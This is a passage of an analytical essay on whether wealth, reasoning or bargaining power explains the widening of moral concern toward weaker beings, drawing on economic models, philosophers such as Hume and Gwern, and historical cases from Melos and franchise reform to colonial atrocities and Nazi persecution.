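| 0.01 | *Y*/50 | any | 0 | 0% |

With *a* = 0.01 and *p* = 1, the threshold is 100, and the share of its wealth that the agent spends on weaker beings levels off at just under 1 percent, however rich it gets. An observer who saw the agent's wealth rise from 50 to 1,000 would see it go from ignoring weaker beings to helping them a little, and might conclude that it had become more caring, even though *a* stayed the same. The economist Robin Hanson similarly appeals to wealth to challenge Michael Huemer's use of the historical trend as evidence of moral truth.

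If *a* is zero, the agent never spends anything on others. Growth can lead an agent to act on a concern that was previously too weak to affect its behaviour, but in this model it can't create that concern.

The price may also rise with wealth, for example if weaker beings live on land that becomes more valuable as the stronger party finds new uses for it. If *p* = *Y*/50, the threshold is always twice the agent's wealth, so an agent with *a* = 0.01 never reaches it. An agent with *a* above 0.02 would pay for some protection whether it was rich or poor.

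The model can include fear as money that the agent thinks it must keep for defence. An agent with 1,000 that sets aside 950 behaves as if it had only 50 and buys no protection for others, whether or not the threat is real.

Buchanan, Powell and Inglehart think a safe upbringing also changes people's values, which in the model would mean raising *a* itself. This claim is about how humans develop and rests on evidence from psychology and surveys, so it would not necessarily hold for an agent that developed in some other way.

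### Whether safety leads to concern or only to peace

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2019), in *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, accept that safety can reduce hostility. But they point out that people who stop fearing outsiders may just start trading with them, and can still regard those with nothing to trade as morally unimportant. Buchanan and Powell concede that fewer threats don't automatically produce deep inclusion, but Persson and Savulescu think the problem is more serious. Buchanan and Powell also describe altruism and exclusivism as "two sides of the same adaptive coin". If human altruism is tied to favouring one's own group, concern for outsiders for their own sake seems impossible.

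Persson and Savulescu reply that altruism may have needed conflict between groups to evolve without needing it to continue. They expect altruism to spread to outsiders who cooperate, and to go further when people deliberately imagine others' suffering and reason about which differences matter. They suggest that drugs or other biomedical treatments might also help. They also criticise the comparison with water fleas, because a flea keeps its armour even after the predators have gone, whereas human hostility can lie dormant and return when a threat appears. If they are right, a long period of peace and prosperity may leave people's capacity for hostility intact.

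In the *Précis* of a later book, *Our Moral Fate*, Buchanan (2020) in effect replies to these critics without mentioning them. He rejects the idea that moral concern widened just because cooperation did, since many animals can never cooperate with us and human rights don't depend on a person's usefulness. His alternative starts from what he calls surplus reproductive success. In his account, humans became so good at reshaping their environment that their moralities no longer had to serve survival and reproduction, and they were free to care about beings who gave them nothing in return. This made wider concern possible, but people also needed mass literacy and a culture in which they expected one another to give reasons.

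So the account still needs to explain why people used the opportunity for kindness. The philosopher Allan Gibbard, in a review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, finds its main thesis highly plausible but asks how people come to believe that they have duties to those who contribute nothing. He thinks much of the answer must be the force of the question "How would you feel if it were done to you?" Rorty would have agreed about the importance of sympathy, and Singer would add the demand for consistency. If any of these answers is right, wealth and security widen moral concern only in agents that can be moved by such a question.

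Persson and Savulescu also doubt how far people's moral concern has widened. Buchanan and Powell emphasise human rights and the ideas behind them, while Persson and Savulescu look at motivation and behaviour, and note that most people in rich countries are complacent about global poverty. Both pairs could be right about what they describe because, as the illustration shows, an agent can be far above the threshold at which it starts to help and still give very little.

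### Help where conditions are harsh

Sauer argues that the luxury-good hypothesis concedes too much to "evolutionary conservatives", who think human nature tightly limits moral inclusion. Poor and violent societies most need wider moral concern but are the least able to develop it on Buchanan and Powell's account. The account also risks circularity if people must be peaceful and prosperous before they can adopt the attitudes that help to make them so.

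Sauer suggests relying less on empathy. He thinks that even in bad conditions, people can learn to feel disgust at cruelty, or stop feeling disgust towards groups they used to despise. Institutions can also get good results from limited goodwill. Markets lead millions of strangers to benefit one another without caring about each other, and elections make ambitious politicians pay attention to voters.

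Buchanan and Powell answer the charge of circularity by arguing that better farming, medicine and public health can make life less harsh before people become more inclusive, after which security and inclusion can reinforce each other. Sauer's remedies also have limits. Disgust is easy to redirect, as the Nazis showed when they portrayed Jews as rats and germs. Markets and elections do most for those who can trade or vote, which leaves out animals.

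### What could reverse the gains, and how to tell

Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly (2019), in their review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, are broadly sympathetic but worry that prosperity harms close relationships. They suggest that global markets and large states may encourage inclusive values while weakening families and communities. They cite an analysis of Gallup polls covering about 1.5 million people in 166 countries, which found that strong social relationships were virtually necessary for being very happy. They mainly object to counting wider concern as progress overall. Buchanan and Powell already allow that more inclusion is not always better and that special ties matter.

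Brownstein and Kelly also think Buchanan and Powell dismiss theories of cultural evolution too quickly. According to these theories, societies built up the norms, skills and institutions behind movements such as abolitionism over many generations, by keeping and copying what worked. If so, wealth and security may partly result from a much longer process that also prepared people for wider moral concern. That would make it harder to tell how much of the change came from wealth itself.

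Finally, they ask why the book says so little about climate change, which could cause real scarcity and make people feel even less secure than they are. Buchanan and Powell recommend reducing disease and poverty, maintaining institutions that help groups cooperate, and countering leaders who spread false fears. A warmer climate could make all of this harder when it is most needed.

A hostile review in The New York Review of Books (2019) rejects the evolutionary approach. It attributes recent setbacks for liberal values to political choices, including liberals' neglect of people whose livelihoods globalisation had destroyed. That explanation is close to the luxury-good hypothesis, which also links intolerance to economic insecurity. The two accounts differ mainly over whether evolution adds anything.

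It is hard to find evidence that would count against Buchanan and Powell's theory, because they say that belief in a threat is enough to cause hostility. Whenever a rich and safe society persecutes a weak group, they can say that people felt threatened. They reply that philosophers no longer treat falsifiability as the main test of a theory, and ask critics to judge theirs by how much it helps explain. But researchers could test it by measuring how threatened people feel before their attitudes change, instead of inferring fear from later hostility.

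## The view that concern follows bargaining power and self-interest

A third explanation of the trend is that strong people treat weaker ones well when they would lose something by mistreating them. The weaker side may be able to fight back, or may be worth more as willing partners than as victims. On this view, better arguments and easier lives matter less, and kind feelings may follow but explain little of the good treatment.

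### Creatures too weak to resist

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a species living among humans that was rational, but so much weaker in body and mind that it could never make us "feel the effects of their resentment". He thought "the laws of humanity" would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could have no rights or property. They would have to give up whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would restrain us.

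Hume used "justice" mainly to mean the rules of property and promises. He thought people keep these rules because they are useful, and he tested this by imagining situations in which they stop being useful. Shipwrecked sailors seize whatever will keep them afloat, no matter who owns it. People who loved their neighbours as much as themselves would not bother marking out their fields. Similarly, the strong gain nothing by accepting rules that protect a party too weak to cause trouble. Annette Baier points out in *Hume on Resentment* that the weak creatures Hume imagined are rational enough to obey orders, hand over their possessions and resent their inferior status. Yet they have no part in the conventions of justice and do not benefit from them.

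This thought experiment isolates the question of whether capability leads to moral concern. Hume lets the creatures keep their reason and takes away only their power, so they are protected only if humans care about them for their own sake. He expected humans to care, but his real examples are less encouraging. He thought humans were plainly in this position with animals. He wrote that Europeans had imagined themselves in the same position with Native Americans, and had thrown off the restraints of justice "and even of humanity". He also said that many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, though he believed women usually won a share of men's rights through charm and persuasion.

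In 416 BC, Athens, then one of the richest and most learned cities in Greece, sent 38 ships and more than 3,000 soldiers to Melos, a small island that had tried to stay neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. In the Greek historian Thucydides' account, the Athenian envoys refused to discuss justice. They held that right matters only when the two sides are about equally strong, and that otherwise "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The Melians looked for leverage by arguing that Athens might fall one day and need mercy itself, and that attacking a neutral island would turn other neutrals into enemies. The envoys answered that sparing a weak island would make Athens look weak to its own subjects. Melos refused to surrender, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery.

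### Growing interdependence

Hume also described how justice might spread. Families join to form a society, then separate societies begin to trade, and each time the rules of justice extend to the new partners. In an article for Beliefnet, the journalist Robert Wright offers a similar idea as a rival, or at least a supplement, to Singer's account. Wright thinks history has drawn people, over greater and greater distances, into more and more non-zero-sum games, in which both sides can win or both can lose.

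Singer treats Plato's advice that Greeks should spare other Greeks as an advance in reasoning. Wright points out that the Greek cities had united to fight Persia, so they depended on each other to survive. He thinks modern armies refrain from killing all the men in a captured city partly because they can't trade with people they kill. Nuclear weapons give countries another reason for restraint, since both sides would lose a nuclear war.

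Wright acknowledges that deciding not to bomb people is different from empathising with them, but he thinks foreign travel, friendships and television encourage empathy by making foreigners harder to caricature. These influences could also make people care about foreigners who have nothing to offer. But Wright sees self-interest as the main cause, and finds this "oddly comforting" because self-interest and technological progress are both dependable. That should comfort only those whom technology makes more useful or more dangerous to the strong.

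### The vote as a concession

During the nineteenth century, European elites gave the vote to poorer men who were likely to use it to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elites did so to avoid revolution.

In their model, a rich minority rules a poor majority. The poor are usually too disorganised to rebel, but in each period they get a real chance with probability *q*. The rich can then tax themselves and hand over money, or they can give the poor the vote. The rich lose less by handing over money, but the poor know that the payments will stop when the danger passes. By assumption, the rich cannot take the vote back, so granting it makes their promise of future payments believable.

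Suppose that a poor person would get *D* per period in a democracy, of which *N* comes from redistribution, and *R* per period after a revolution. Let *β* be the weight that people give to the next period compared with this one. Payments in dangerous periods are then enough to prevent a revolution only if

*D* − *β*(1 − *q*)*N* ≥ *R*

The term after the minus sign is what the poor expect to lose because the rich stop paying in quiet periods. With invented values of *D* = 15, *N* = 5, *R* = 13 and *β* = 0.9, the rich can keep power by making payments if *q* is above about 0.56. If the threat is rarer than that, they have to grant the vote. If the poor can never rebel, the rich neither grant the vote nor make payments, and each poor person lives on 10 per period, which leaves the poor in much the same position as Hume's creatures.

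A group that poses a constant threat may be less likely to win the vote than one that poses a threat only occasionally. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party, responded to unrest by creating a welfare state, while Britain and France extended the vote.

Earl Grey, the British prime minister, introduced his reform bill in 1831 after two decades of riots, and told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". But he had to win over reluctant colleagues, which gave him a reason to exaggerate the danger. The reform of 1867 came a year after riots in Hyde Park and increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to about 19 percent in 1927, and the share of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 percent in 1870 to 100 percent in 1900.

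Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions abroad to measure how threatened a country's rulers felt. In Europe between 1820 and 1938, each additional revolutionary event was associated with an increase of about 2 percentage points in the share of men who could vote in neighbouring countries, and with 75 percent higher odds of a suffrage reform. These estimates control for income, education, urbanisation and war. An unmeasured cause could still explain the pattern, but Aidt and Jensen calculate that its influence would have to be at least 2.5 times that of the factors they measured. The abstract of an earlier version of the paper reports little support for modernisation theory, which attributes democracy to economic and social development. This counts against wealth and education as explanations for the spread of the vote.

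The elite may also have stood to gain from extending the vote. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, argue that politicians with few voters to please can win elections by handing out favours. When the electorate grows, favours reach a smaller share of voters, so politicians have more reason to offer things that benefit everyone, such as sewers and clean water. Members of the elite who had received no favours would welcome this shift. British cities badly needed these services. In the 1830s, life expectancy in the large provincial cities was only 29 years, and epidemics that began in poor districts spread to rich ones.

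Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 percent in 1790 to 41 percent in 1890, much of it for public health. Poor relief fell after the 1832 reform, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the elite was buying off the poor. Lizzeri and Persico still consider their account compatible with a threat of revolution. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* also explains the 1832 reform by what its supporters wanted from government, but argues that they mainly wanted to constrain the executive.

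If Lizzeri and Persico are right, the poor benefited without having to frighten anyone, because they shared a city, and its diseases, with the rich. Weak groups can gain from this kind of shared interest without any bargaining power, but only while the strong can't easily protect themselves separately.

Acemoglu and Robinson admit that the threat of revolution does little to explain why women won the vote. British suffragettes bombed railway stations but never came close to overthrowing the state. Acemoglu and Robinson think women won the vote in 1918 and 1928 mostly because social values had changed. They add that women's suffrage did little to redistribute money from rich to poor, so the elite had less reason to resist it.

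### Why men gave rights to wives

Legislatures elected only by men granted married women important legal rights well before women could vote. Before 1830, a wife in England or the United States could not own property, make contracts, control her earnings or claim rights over her children. Maine allowed wives to own separate property in 1844, and England passed its first Married Women's Property Act in 1870. In *Women's Liberation*, the economists Doepke and Tertilt (2009) ask what men gained from giving up this power.

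Doepke and Tertilt argue that a man benefits from having power over his own wife but can lose from other men's power over theirs. He wants his sons-in-law to treat his daughters well. He also wants his children to marry educated people, and Doepke and Tertilt assume that children get more schooling when their mothers have more say, because mothers care more about their children's welfare. As new technology made education more valuable, these considerations mattered more to men. Past a certain point, a man would vote to give all wives rights even though his own wife would gain them too.

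The timing fits this explanation. The share of English children aged 5 to 14 who attended school rose from under 10 percent in 1850 to about 70 percent by 1900, and debates about wives' rights came to focus less on husbands and more on children. Women's growing role in the workforce is a less likely explanation, because only 13 percent of married women in England and fewer than 5 percent in the United States were in the labour force at the end of the century.

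Fernandez (2010) similarly compares men's welfare with and without wives' property rights, using a model in which parents leave capital to their children. Marginal Revolution's *Women's liberation as a financial innovation* (2019) quotes a study by Moshe Hazan, David Weiss and Hosny Zoabi, who found that these rights increased the supply of credit in American states and helped those states industrialise. This suggests that many men benefited, though it doesn't show that legislators expected to benefit.

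A law may have little effect if the people who must obey it gain nothing from it. Turkey replaced religious family law with a secular civil code in 1926. According to Doepke and Tertilt, women's position improved markedly in the cities but changed little in the countryside, where families remained large.

The theory relies on affection as well as self-interest. It assumes that men love their daughters, and a man who cared only about himself would have much less reason to support the reforms. Doepke and Tertilt show how concern for a few people could lead someone to protect many others, but they assume that initial concern rather than explain it.

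### Infants and orphans

If concern follows bargaining power, weak groups should gain protection when they acquire leverage, or when they become more useful as free partners than under compulsion. Usefulness alone isn't enough, since slaveholders found slaves very useful. Groups that meet neither condition should stay unprotected, however rich and educated the strong become. Animals seem to fit this prediction, but people may neglect them for other reasons, such as their species, so humans who can't bargain are a better test.

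Greek and Roman parents could abandon unwanted newborns, and Roman emperors did not make killing an infant a capital crime until AD 374. In 1739, Thomas Coram founded London's Foundling Hospital. Between 1756 and 1760, Parliament paid the hospital to accept every baby brought to it, and it took in nearly 15,000. About two thirds of them died, and Parliament withdrew the money.

English law began to give more weight to children's interests in the nineteenth century. An act of 1839 allowed courts to give separated mothers custody of children under seven. In an 1849 decision that Doepke and Tertilt cite, the Lord Chancellor held that courts should do what seemed best for the children, whatever pain this caused the parents. Parliament made schooling compulsory in 1880. It passed its first general act against cruelty to children in 1889, 67 years after its first act against cruelty to cattle.

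Children grow up to be workers, soldiers and taxpayers, so self-interest can explain why adults paid for schools as education became more valuable. It explains less well why Parliament punished parents for cruelty.

Children in orphanages have the same potential but often lack parents who can speak for them. Romania's government restricted abortion in 1966 to increase the population. When the communist regime fell in 1989, more than 100,000 children were living in state institutions, many in terrible conditions. Most had living parents, who were often too poor to keep them. The state had neglected these children even though it wanted future workers. Conditions improved after foreign journalists publicised the neglect and the European Union pressed Romania to reform. A 2004 law barred institutions from taking children under two, except those with severe disabilities.

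### People with severe cognitive disabilities

People with the most severe cognitive disabilities will never vote, strike or do paid work, so they come closest to the powerless creatures Hume described. In the late 1840s, American reformers opened schools for people with cognitive disabilities, hoping to teach them to support themselves. When many pupils did not become self-supporting, superintendents increasingly ran the schools as institutions where people stayed for life. In Britain, the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913 gave authorities wide powers to confine people they classed as "mental defectives".

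Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907. Twenty years later, the US Supreme Court upheld a similar Virginia law in *Buck v. Bell* by eight votes to one. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom had mild disabilities or none. Sweden, a democracy with a growing welfare state, sterilised about 63,000 people between 1935 and 1975, though historians disagree about how many freely consented. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people under a law of 1933. In 1940 and 1941, it killed about 70,000 patients in gas chambers. Doctors chose the victims using forms that recorded what work each patient could do.

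Buchanan and Powell treat eugenics as a false alarm about a threat to society. Its victims had little power to bargain or resist, which helps explain why it did them so much harm.

Events since the 1960s fit the prediction less well. The number of people in American state institutions for the intellectually disabled peaked at about 195,000 in 1967 and fell to around 20,000 by the late 2010s. In 1975, Congress required states that took federal education money to teach all disabled children, including those with the most severe disabilities. Virginia repealed its sterilisation law in 1974, and Sweden replaced its own soon afterwards. Severely disabled people had not become more useful or better able to punish anyone. Some states may have hoped to save money by closing institutions, but that doesn't explain why they paid to teach children who would never hold a job.

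### Whether other people can supply the leverage

A defender of the bargaining view can reply that these groups had leverage through relatives who loved them, advocates who took up their cause, and the many people who feared ending up in the same condition.

Relatives clearly made a difference. American parents of disabled children formed a national association in 1950. Its Pennsylvania branch sued the state in 1971 for excluding their children from school, and won a settlement the following year. Parents also sued New York over Willowbrook, an institution on Staten Island, after a television report in 1972 showed residents living naked in filth. Parents can vote and hire lawyers, which gave officials a reason to listen, but they used that power for their children only because they already loved them. Disabled children had parents during the worst decades too, though, and many of those parents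 followed doctors' advice to send their children away. The parents of the 1970s were better organised and found judges and voters more willing to support them.

Advocates with no family connection to the people they help are harder to explain on the bargaining view. Coram had no children of his own and spent 17 years seeking support for his hospital. If people like him supply the leverage that the weak lack, moral concern explains part of what the view attributes to self-interest. A defender could still make the narrower claim that concern for the weak changes how people treat them only when someone with influence acts on it.

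Fear of sharing the victims' fate can lead people to oppose killing even when they feel no concern for the victims. In August 1941, the German bishop Clemens von Galen preached against the killing of patients, warning that the same reasoning would condemn disabled soldiers and everyone who grew old and weak. Hitler halted the gassings later that month, though historians disagree about how much the sermon influenced his decision. Doctors and nurses went on killing patients less openly, with drugs and starvation.

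The Melians had made a similar appeal to the Athenians' fear for their own future, but it did not save them. About ten years later, in 405 BC, Sparta destroyed the Athenian fleet. According to the historian Xenophon, nobody in Athens slept that night because they expected to suffer what they had done to Melos and other cities.

This fear also applies to some conditions more than others. Anyone may develop dementia, but no adult will become an infant again or acquire a disability that begins at birth. Adults could have a disabled child, though, so the fear may lead them to support protection for such children. Family ties and this fear may help to explain why the law protects severely disabled people much better than animals with similar mental abilities. Bargaining power can't explain the difference, because neither group has any. Singer's argument doesn't justify it, and Wright's Beliefnet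 article mentions the controversy over Singer's view that parents of severely disabled newborns should have the option of euthanasia. Beings that have no relatives among the strong, and whose condition the strong could never share, would have to depend on advocates.

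## The view that concern shifts rather than grows

The explanations from reasoning, wealth and bargaining power all rest on the premise that moral concern has grown. The essayist Gwern Branwen doubts this premise in *The Narrowing Circle*. Gwern argues that people who describe a widening circle count the groups that modern societies have begun to include and overlook those they have dropped. The dropped beings are easy to overlook because most modern people think they don't exist or never had a claim to concern. A historian who shared the beliefs of an ancient Greek might conclude that societies withdrew moral concern from a great many beings over the same centuries.

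### Gods, the dead and prisoners

The gods have lost the most moral concern. Ancient societies gave them property, food and obedience. In Herodotus, a messenger told the Athenians that he had met the god Pan on the road and that Pan had complained of neglect, and the Athenians made amends. Modern societies give gods very little, and even people who profess belief rarely let a sacred place block a profitable building project.

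Concern for the dead has also declined. William of Wykeham, a bishop of Winchester, founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, mainly so that its members would pray for his soul. He provided for ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, and ordered the college to keep them even if its income failed. Gwern quotes Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college, who reported that it had only one chaplain and no clerks, and prayed for Wykeham just twice a year. English law restricts trusts that would carry out a dead person's wishes forever. Europeans once ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint.

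Gwern's other examples include sacred animals, fetuses and prisoners. Gwern quotes the journalist Adam Gopnik as saying that at least 50,000 American men wake up in solitary confinement each day, and the US Justice Department estimated that 216,000 people were sexually abused in detention in 2008. According to Gwern, some northern European peoples used little judicial torture before Roman rule, more under Rome, less afterwards, and more again when growing medieval states revived Roman law. If concern moves in cycles like this, a few centuries of improvement could be a single upswing. Gwern thinks the evidence is too weak to tell whether people care more or less about future generations than they used to.

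### Losing a belief and losing concern

The main reply is that people who stop believing in a being have not stopped caring about it. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who thought that Europeans stopped executing witches because they no longer believed that anyone had magical powers, and who saw no moral advance in that. Nobody would call a man humane for putting away his mousetraps because he thought there were no mice in the house. By the same reasoning, it is not callous to stop putting out milk for a cat after learning that the cat never existed.

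The reply removes some supposed gains in moral concern as well as some supposed losses. Anyone who denies that the gods are victims of modern indifference must also deny that the end of witch trials was a triumph of compassion. Gwern makes a similar point about treason. The United States has not executed anyone for it in decades, but it also has no enemy that could invade with a traitor's help. Gwern suspects that a real threat would bring the executions back.

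Gwern's argument that people have dropped gods from their moral concern mostly fails, because losing belief in a god is different from ceasing to care about a being one believes in. Some believers do little for the gods they profess to worship, which still supports the argument, but they may just believe less firmly than their ancestors did. Sacred animals are different because snakes and cows certainly exist, and many lost protection when people stopped associating them with gods. But someone who fed a temple snake only to please a god was not concerned for the snake itself, so the end of that care involved little loss of moral concern.

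Sacred places have no interests of their own, unless spirits live in them, but the people who revere them do. In 2020 the mining company Rio Tinto blew up rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Western Australia that were sacred to the Puutu Kunti Kurrama and Pinikura people. The company knew about these people and what the site meant to them. This part of Gwern's case still holds, but as a criticism of how the strong treat living people.

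The dead are harder to classify. Wykeham existed, and the fellows of New College know what he wanted. Most of them presumably don't believe in purgatory, which explains why they don't pray for him, but not why his wishes should carry no weight. Philosophers disagree about whether a dead person can still have interests. If they can, disregarding their wishes is a real narrowing of moral concern, and it fits the bargaining view well, since the dead can't push back. The argument about fetuses also depends on a disputed moral question. Both sides agree that fetuses exist but disagree about their moral standing, so calling legal abortion a narrowing of the circle presupposes one side's answer.

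Prisoners and victims of torture are Gwern's best examples, because nobody has doubted that they exist and can suffer. Trained jurists and increasingly powerful governments revived torture in the Middle Ages, which counts against the idea that learning or power reliably brings kindness. The evidence on prisons is more mixed. Eighteenth-century England hanged people for theft, so it is hard to say that modern prisoners are worse off than earlier ones. But between the early 1970s and 2008, the share of Americans who were incarcerated rose more than fourfold while the country grew much richer.

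Gwern therefore shows that some of the apparent trend comes from choosing which groups to count. The essay gives less support to the idea that losses of moral concern have matched gains among beings that plainly exist. Whether they have depends on how the strong have treated people who undeniably existed and suffered.

### Conquest under a wide gap in power

British colonists settled in Tasmania in 1803, when about 4,000 to 6,000 Aboriginal people lived there, though estimates vary. The colonists took over hunting grounds for their sheep. In the war that followed, from the mid-1820s to 1832, Aboriginal people killed more than 200 colonists, and colonists killed an estimated 600 to 900 Aboriginal people. Disease killed many others. In 1830 the governor, George Arthur, sent about 2,200 men in a long line across the settled districts to drive out the remaining Aboriginal people. By 1835 officials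 had moved most of the survivors, about 200 people, to Flinders Island. Only 47 were still alive when the government closed the settlement in 1847. Many Aboriginal Tasmanians today descend from women whom seal hunters took to other islands.

Contemporaries justified this as self-defence. In 1826 the *Colonial Times*, a local newspaper, urged the government to remove the Aboriginal people, warning that they would otherwise be "hunted down like wild beasts, and destroyed". Arthur's government distributed picture boards showing that it would hang a white man who killed a black man, as it would a black man who killed a white man, but it never hanged a colonist for killing an Aboriginal person. In 1830, when few Aboriginal people were left, the colonial secretary in London, Sir George Murray, warned that trying to exterminate them would leave "an indelible stain" on the British government. Darwin,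 who visited Tasmania in 1836, blamed the conflict on the "infamous conduct" of his countrymen. Yet in *The Descent of Man*, which also describes sympathy spreading to all humanity, he predicted that "the civilised races" would almost certainly exterminate and replace "the savage races".

The Congo Free State began with promises of kindness. King Leopold II of Belgium called the opening of central Africa to civilisation "a crusade worthy of this century of progress". At a conference in Berlin in 1884 and 1885, the colonial powers pledged to "watch over the preservation of the native tribes" and recognised the Congo as Leopold's personal possession. The pneumatic tyre, invented in 1888, greatly increased demand for rubber, which grew wild in the Congo's forests. Leopold's agents held women hostage until the men brought in enough rubber, and soldiers cut off the hands of people they shot to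 prove that they hadn't wasted bullets. Historians estimate that the population fell by between about 1 million and 10 million or more from 1885 to 1908, mostly because of disease and hunger. The estimates vary so widely because nobody took a proper census until the 1920s.

George Washington Williams, a Black American historian, published an open letter to King Leopold in 1890 accusing his government of cruelty and fraud. E. D. Morel, a shipping clerk, later noticed that ships brought rubber and ivory from the Congo and carried back mostly guns and ammunition, and he concluded that Leopold was using forced labour. Morel founded a reform association in 1904, soon after the British consul Roger Casement reported on the abuses. Missionaries showed audiences photographs of mutilated children. In 1908 the Belgian state took the colony from the king.

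In January 1904, the Herero of German South West Africa, now Namibia, rebelled against settlers who were taking their land and cattle, and killed more than 100 settlers. After defeating the Herero in August, General Lothar von Trotha drove them into the desert and cut them off from water. In October he announced that "every Herero, with or without a gun, with or without cattle, will be shot". Thousands more died in labour camps. A common estimate is that about 65,000 of 80,000 Herero had died by 1908, along with half of the 20,000 Nama, who had also rebelled. Historians dispute the size of both populations before the war.

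Trotha thought he was fighting a racial war that could end only in one side's destruction. The colony's governor, Theodor Leutwein, objected that Germans needed the Herero as cattle breeders and labourers. The socialist leader August Bebel denounced the war in parliament. Chancellor Bülow persuaded the Kaiser to withdraw Trotha's extermination order in December 1904, arguing that it was un-Christian and would damage Germany's reputation. Germans gave moral, economic and diplomatic reasons for restraint within a few months of each other, but too late to save most of the Herero.

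These are failures to widen concern, since the conquerors had never given their victims equal standing. They are still strong evidence against the idea that power over others makes people kind. They are also evidence against the idea that technical knowledge does, because the conquerors had far more of it than their victims.

The three cases are less decisive about security. Settlers in Tasmania and South West Africa were afraid, so Buchanan and Powell, who think that threats narrow concern, could explain much of the violence there. Leopold was in no danger from the Congolese and wanted money. The Congo is therefore the best evidence of the three that a rich and safe person can remain indifferent to mass suffering. But his critics were also safe and educated, and most of them had little to gain from helping people who could never repay them. A more important difference was how much each side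 would lose through restraint. Murray stood to lose no pasture if the Tasmanians were spared, and Morel stood to lose no rubber profits if forced labour ended. New technology also made restraint more expensive by raising the value of what the victims had, as in the earlier illustration, where the price of protecting weaker beings rises with wealth.

### Nazi Germany

The persecution of Germany's Jews is a clearer case of narrowing. German Jews had gained legal equality throughout the country by 1871, and about 12,000 died fighting for Germany in the First World War. In 1933 they made up less than 1 percent of the population. The Nazi government dismissed Jewish civil servants that April, took away Jews' citizenship rights in 1935 and organised a nationwide pogrom in 1938. By 1945 Germany and its collaborators had murdered about 6 million Jews across Europe. They had also murdered at least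 200,000 disabled people, including patients whom doctors selected for the gas chambers.

The same government passed one of the world's strictest animal protection laws in November 1933. German law had previously punished cruelty to animals only if it happened in public or caused offence. The new law banned unnecessary cruelty anywhere and restricted experiments on animals, though scientists could get permission to continue theirs. Its stated aim was to protect animals for their own sake. Hermann Göring had threatened that August to send people who experimented on animals to concentration camps. Some of this concern was a pretext for persecuting Jews, since a law passed in April required butchers to stun animals before slaughter, which effectively outlawed kosher meat. But the November law also covered hunting dogs, horses and laboratory animals, so the Nazis' interest in animals went beyond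 persecution.

Gwern cites the Nazis' love of animals and suggests that favouring one group may require disfavouring another. This is too strong, since some people have championed several groups. The British politician Thomas Fowell Buxton chaired the first meeting of the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals in 1824, led the campaign against slavery in Parliament, and later headed an inquiry into the treatment of Aboriginal peoples. The Nazi case does show that concern for one kind of weaker being doesn't ensure concern for another. The Nazis' concern didn't protect all animals either. In 1942 the government forbade Jews to keep pets, and the Dresden diarist Victor Klemperer had to have his cat killed.

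Education did little to prevent this. Eight of the fifteen officials who met at Wannsee in January 1942 to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews held doctorates, and almost half of Germany's doctors joined the Nazi party. Defenders of Singer's or Pinker's view could point out that Nazi racial theory was false and that the government drove out or silenced many scholars who might have exposed its errors. But many well-trained people accepted the theory willingly, and some built careers on it. The case refutes the claim that scientific learning is enough to protect the weak, though not the claim that open argument helps.

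Poverty can't explain the worst of the persecution of Jews either. About 6 million Germans were out of work when the Nazis came to power, and economic misery had helped the party win votes. But persecution intensified as the economy recovered, and the 1938 pogrom took place when Germany was short of workers. Germans may still have felt threatened, since the government constantly told them that Jews were dangerous. So the case counts against a simple link between prosperity and moral concern, but not against the broader theory that people's concern narrows when they believe they are under threat.

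Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth found that German towns that massacred Jews during the Black Death were more likely to attack Jews in the 1920s and to support the Nazi party. These local attitudes apparently survived nearly six centuries of economic growth and rising literacy.

### Cold weather and failed rains

Historical cases rarely let researchers separate the effects of insecurity from those of other conditions that may accompany it. Weather can help, because people don't choose it and a bad season lowers farmers' incomes whatever they believe. Anderson, Johnson and Koyama (2017), in *Jewish Persecutions and Weather Shocks*, used it to study 936 European cities with Jewish communities between 1100 and 1800. They counted 821 expulsions and 545 other major acts of violence, 1,366 persecutions in total, and matched these with growing-season temperatures that climate scientists had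 reconstructed from tree rings, ice cores and written records. In their main estimates, they compared each city with itself at other times and removed changes common to the whole of Europe.

In an average five-year period, about 2 percent of Jewish communities suffered a persecution. After five years about a third of a degree Celsius colder than usual, the figure was 3 to 3.5 percent. When the mass expulsions from Spain in 1492 and Portugal in 1497 are left out, the increase was only half a percentage point. The effect was also weaker and statistically uncertain in the strictest test using yearly data. But colder weather in future years did not predict persecution, as it might have if a hidden factor had produced the pattern.

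Cold weather was about twice as dangerous for Jews in weak states as in stronger ones. Anderson and colleagues' explanation is that rulers protected Jewish moneylenders because they could tax them heavily. People at the time compared Jews to sponges that soaked up the people's money for the ruler to squeeze out. When harvests failed and crowds looked for someone to blame, strong rulers could still protect Jews, but weak ones often couldn't. In France in 1320, after several disastrous harvests, bands of peasants attacked royal castles and then massacred Jews across the south, wherever royal authority was weak.

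The link with temperature disappeared after about 1600. Stronger states and better-connected markets probably contributed, though many Jews had also moved east by then. The more capable governments protected Jews mainly because Jews were useful to them. Germany's government in 1942 was far stronger than any medieval king's, and it used its strength to murder Jews. State capacity seems to help rulers carry out whatever policy they have.

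Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama (2017), in *Economic Shocks, Inter-Ethnic Complementarities and the Persecution of Minorities*, similarly argue that during the Black Death pogroms, a town's incentive to attack its Jews depended on whether their work complemented or competed with their neighbours'. So the medieval evidence supports the bargaining view at least as much as the view that security makes people care.

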